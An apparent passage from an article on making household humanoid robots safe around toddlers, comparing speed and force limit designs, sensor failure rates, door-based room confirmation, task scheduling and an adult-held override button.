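| Always limited | nothing changes, because no limit depends on detection | a 20 m trip takes 83 seconds instead of 14; no heavy lifting at any time |
| Limited only when the robot detects a child | the robot is at full speed and strength beside the child | little in an empty home; more if false alarms keep slowing the robot |
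| Limited unless the area is confirmed clear | a broken or uncertain sensor leaves the limits on; a false "clear" removes them | heavy or fast work has to wait until children are elsewhere |

For a plush toy or a small wheeled companion, which has no heavy work to do, the always-limited design is the obvious choice.

The other two designs differ mainly in how the robot behaves when its sensors give no usable reading. Suppose that in 100 encounters with a child, the sensors correctly detect the child 90 times, give no usable reading 9 times and wrongly report a clear room once. A robot that slows only when it detects a child would operate at full strength in 10 of those encounters, compared with one for a robot that first needs confirmation that the room is clear.

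How the robot confirms that no child is in the room matters more than the quality of its camera. A camera can show that a child is present much more convincingly than it can show that nobody is behind the sofa. A switch that detects that the door is closed provides better evidence, especially if an adult has also checked the room. The adult's word alone is not enough, since each parent may think the toddler is with the other.

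A rough calculation with invented rates shows how much the door helps. NEO's battery lasts about four hours, so suppose the robot works four hours a day and a child approaches it twice an hour. If the robot slows only when it detects a child, and it misses 1% of approaches, it will be at full strength beside a child about once every 12 or 13 days. Now suppose it uses full strength for only one hour a day, behind a closed door. If a child gets in on one day in 100, and the sensors miss that child 1% of the time, the same thing will happen once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. The second result assumes that the door and the sensors fail independently, which is more plausible for a door and a camera than for two cameras in the same dark room.

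The limits also have to apply again as soon as the door opens. A robot walking at 1.4 m/s needs about 2.5 m to stop before it meets a toddler running towards it, so it should slow down whenever it is within that distance of the door. A door lock that holds until the robot has stopped, like a washing machine's, would be safer for the toddler but could block an escape from a fire.

Much of a robot's heavy work can wait until children are out of the house. Road to VR points out that a robot's speed matters less when owners can schedule its tasks for times when they are out, and 1X already lets owners schedule sessions with its remote operators. A sleeping toddler still counts as present, because toddlers wake up and wander.

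A robot may have to do an urgent job while a toddler is in the room, such as helping a grandparent who has fallen. Because the area around it isn't clear, the robot has to keep its force low when the family most needs its strength. A maker could add a button that an adult beside the robot holds down to allow more force but not more speed, with the usual limits returning on release. The adult would then have to keep the toddler away for a minute or two, which is far more realistic than asking a parent to watch the robot all day.
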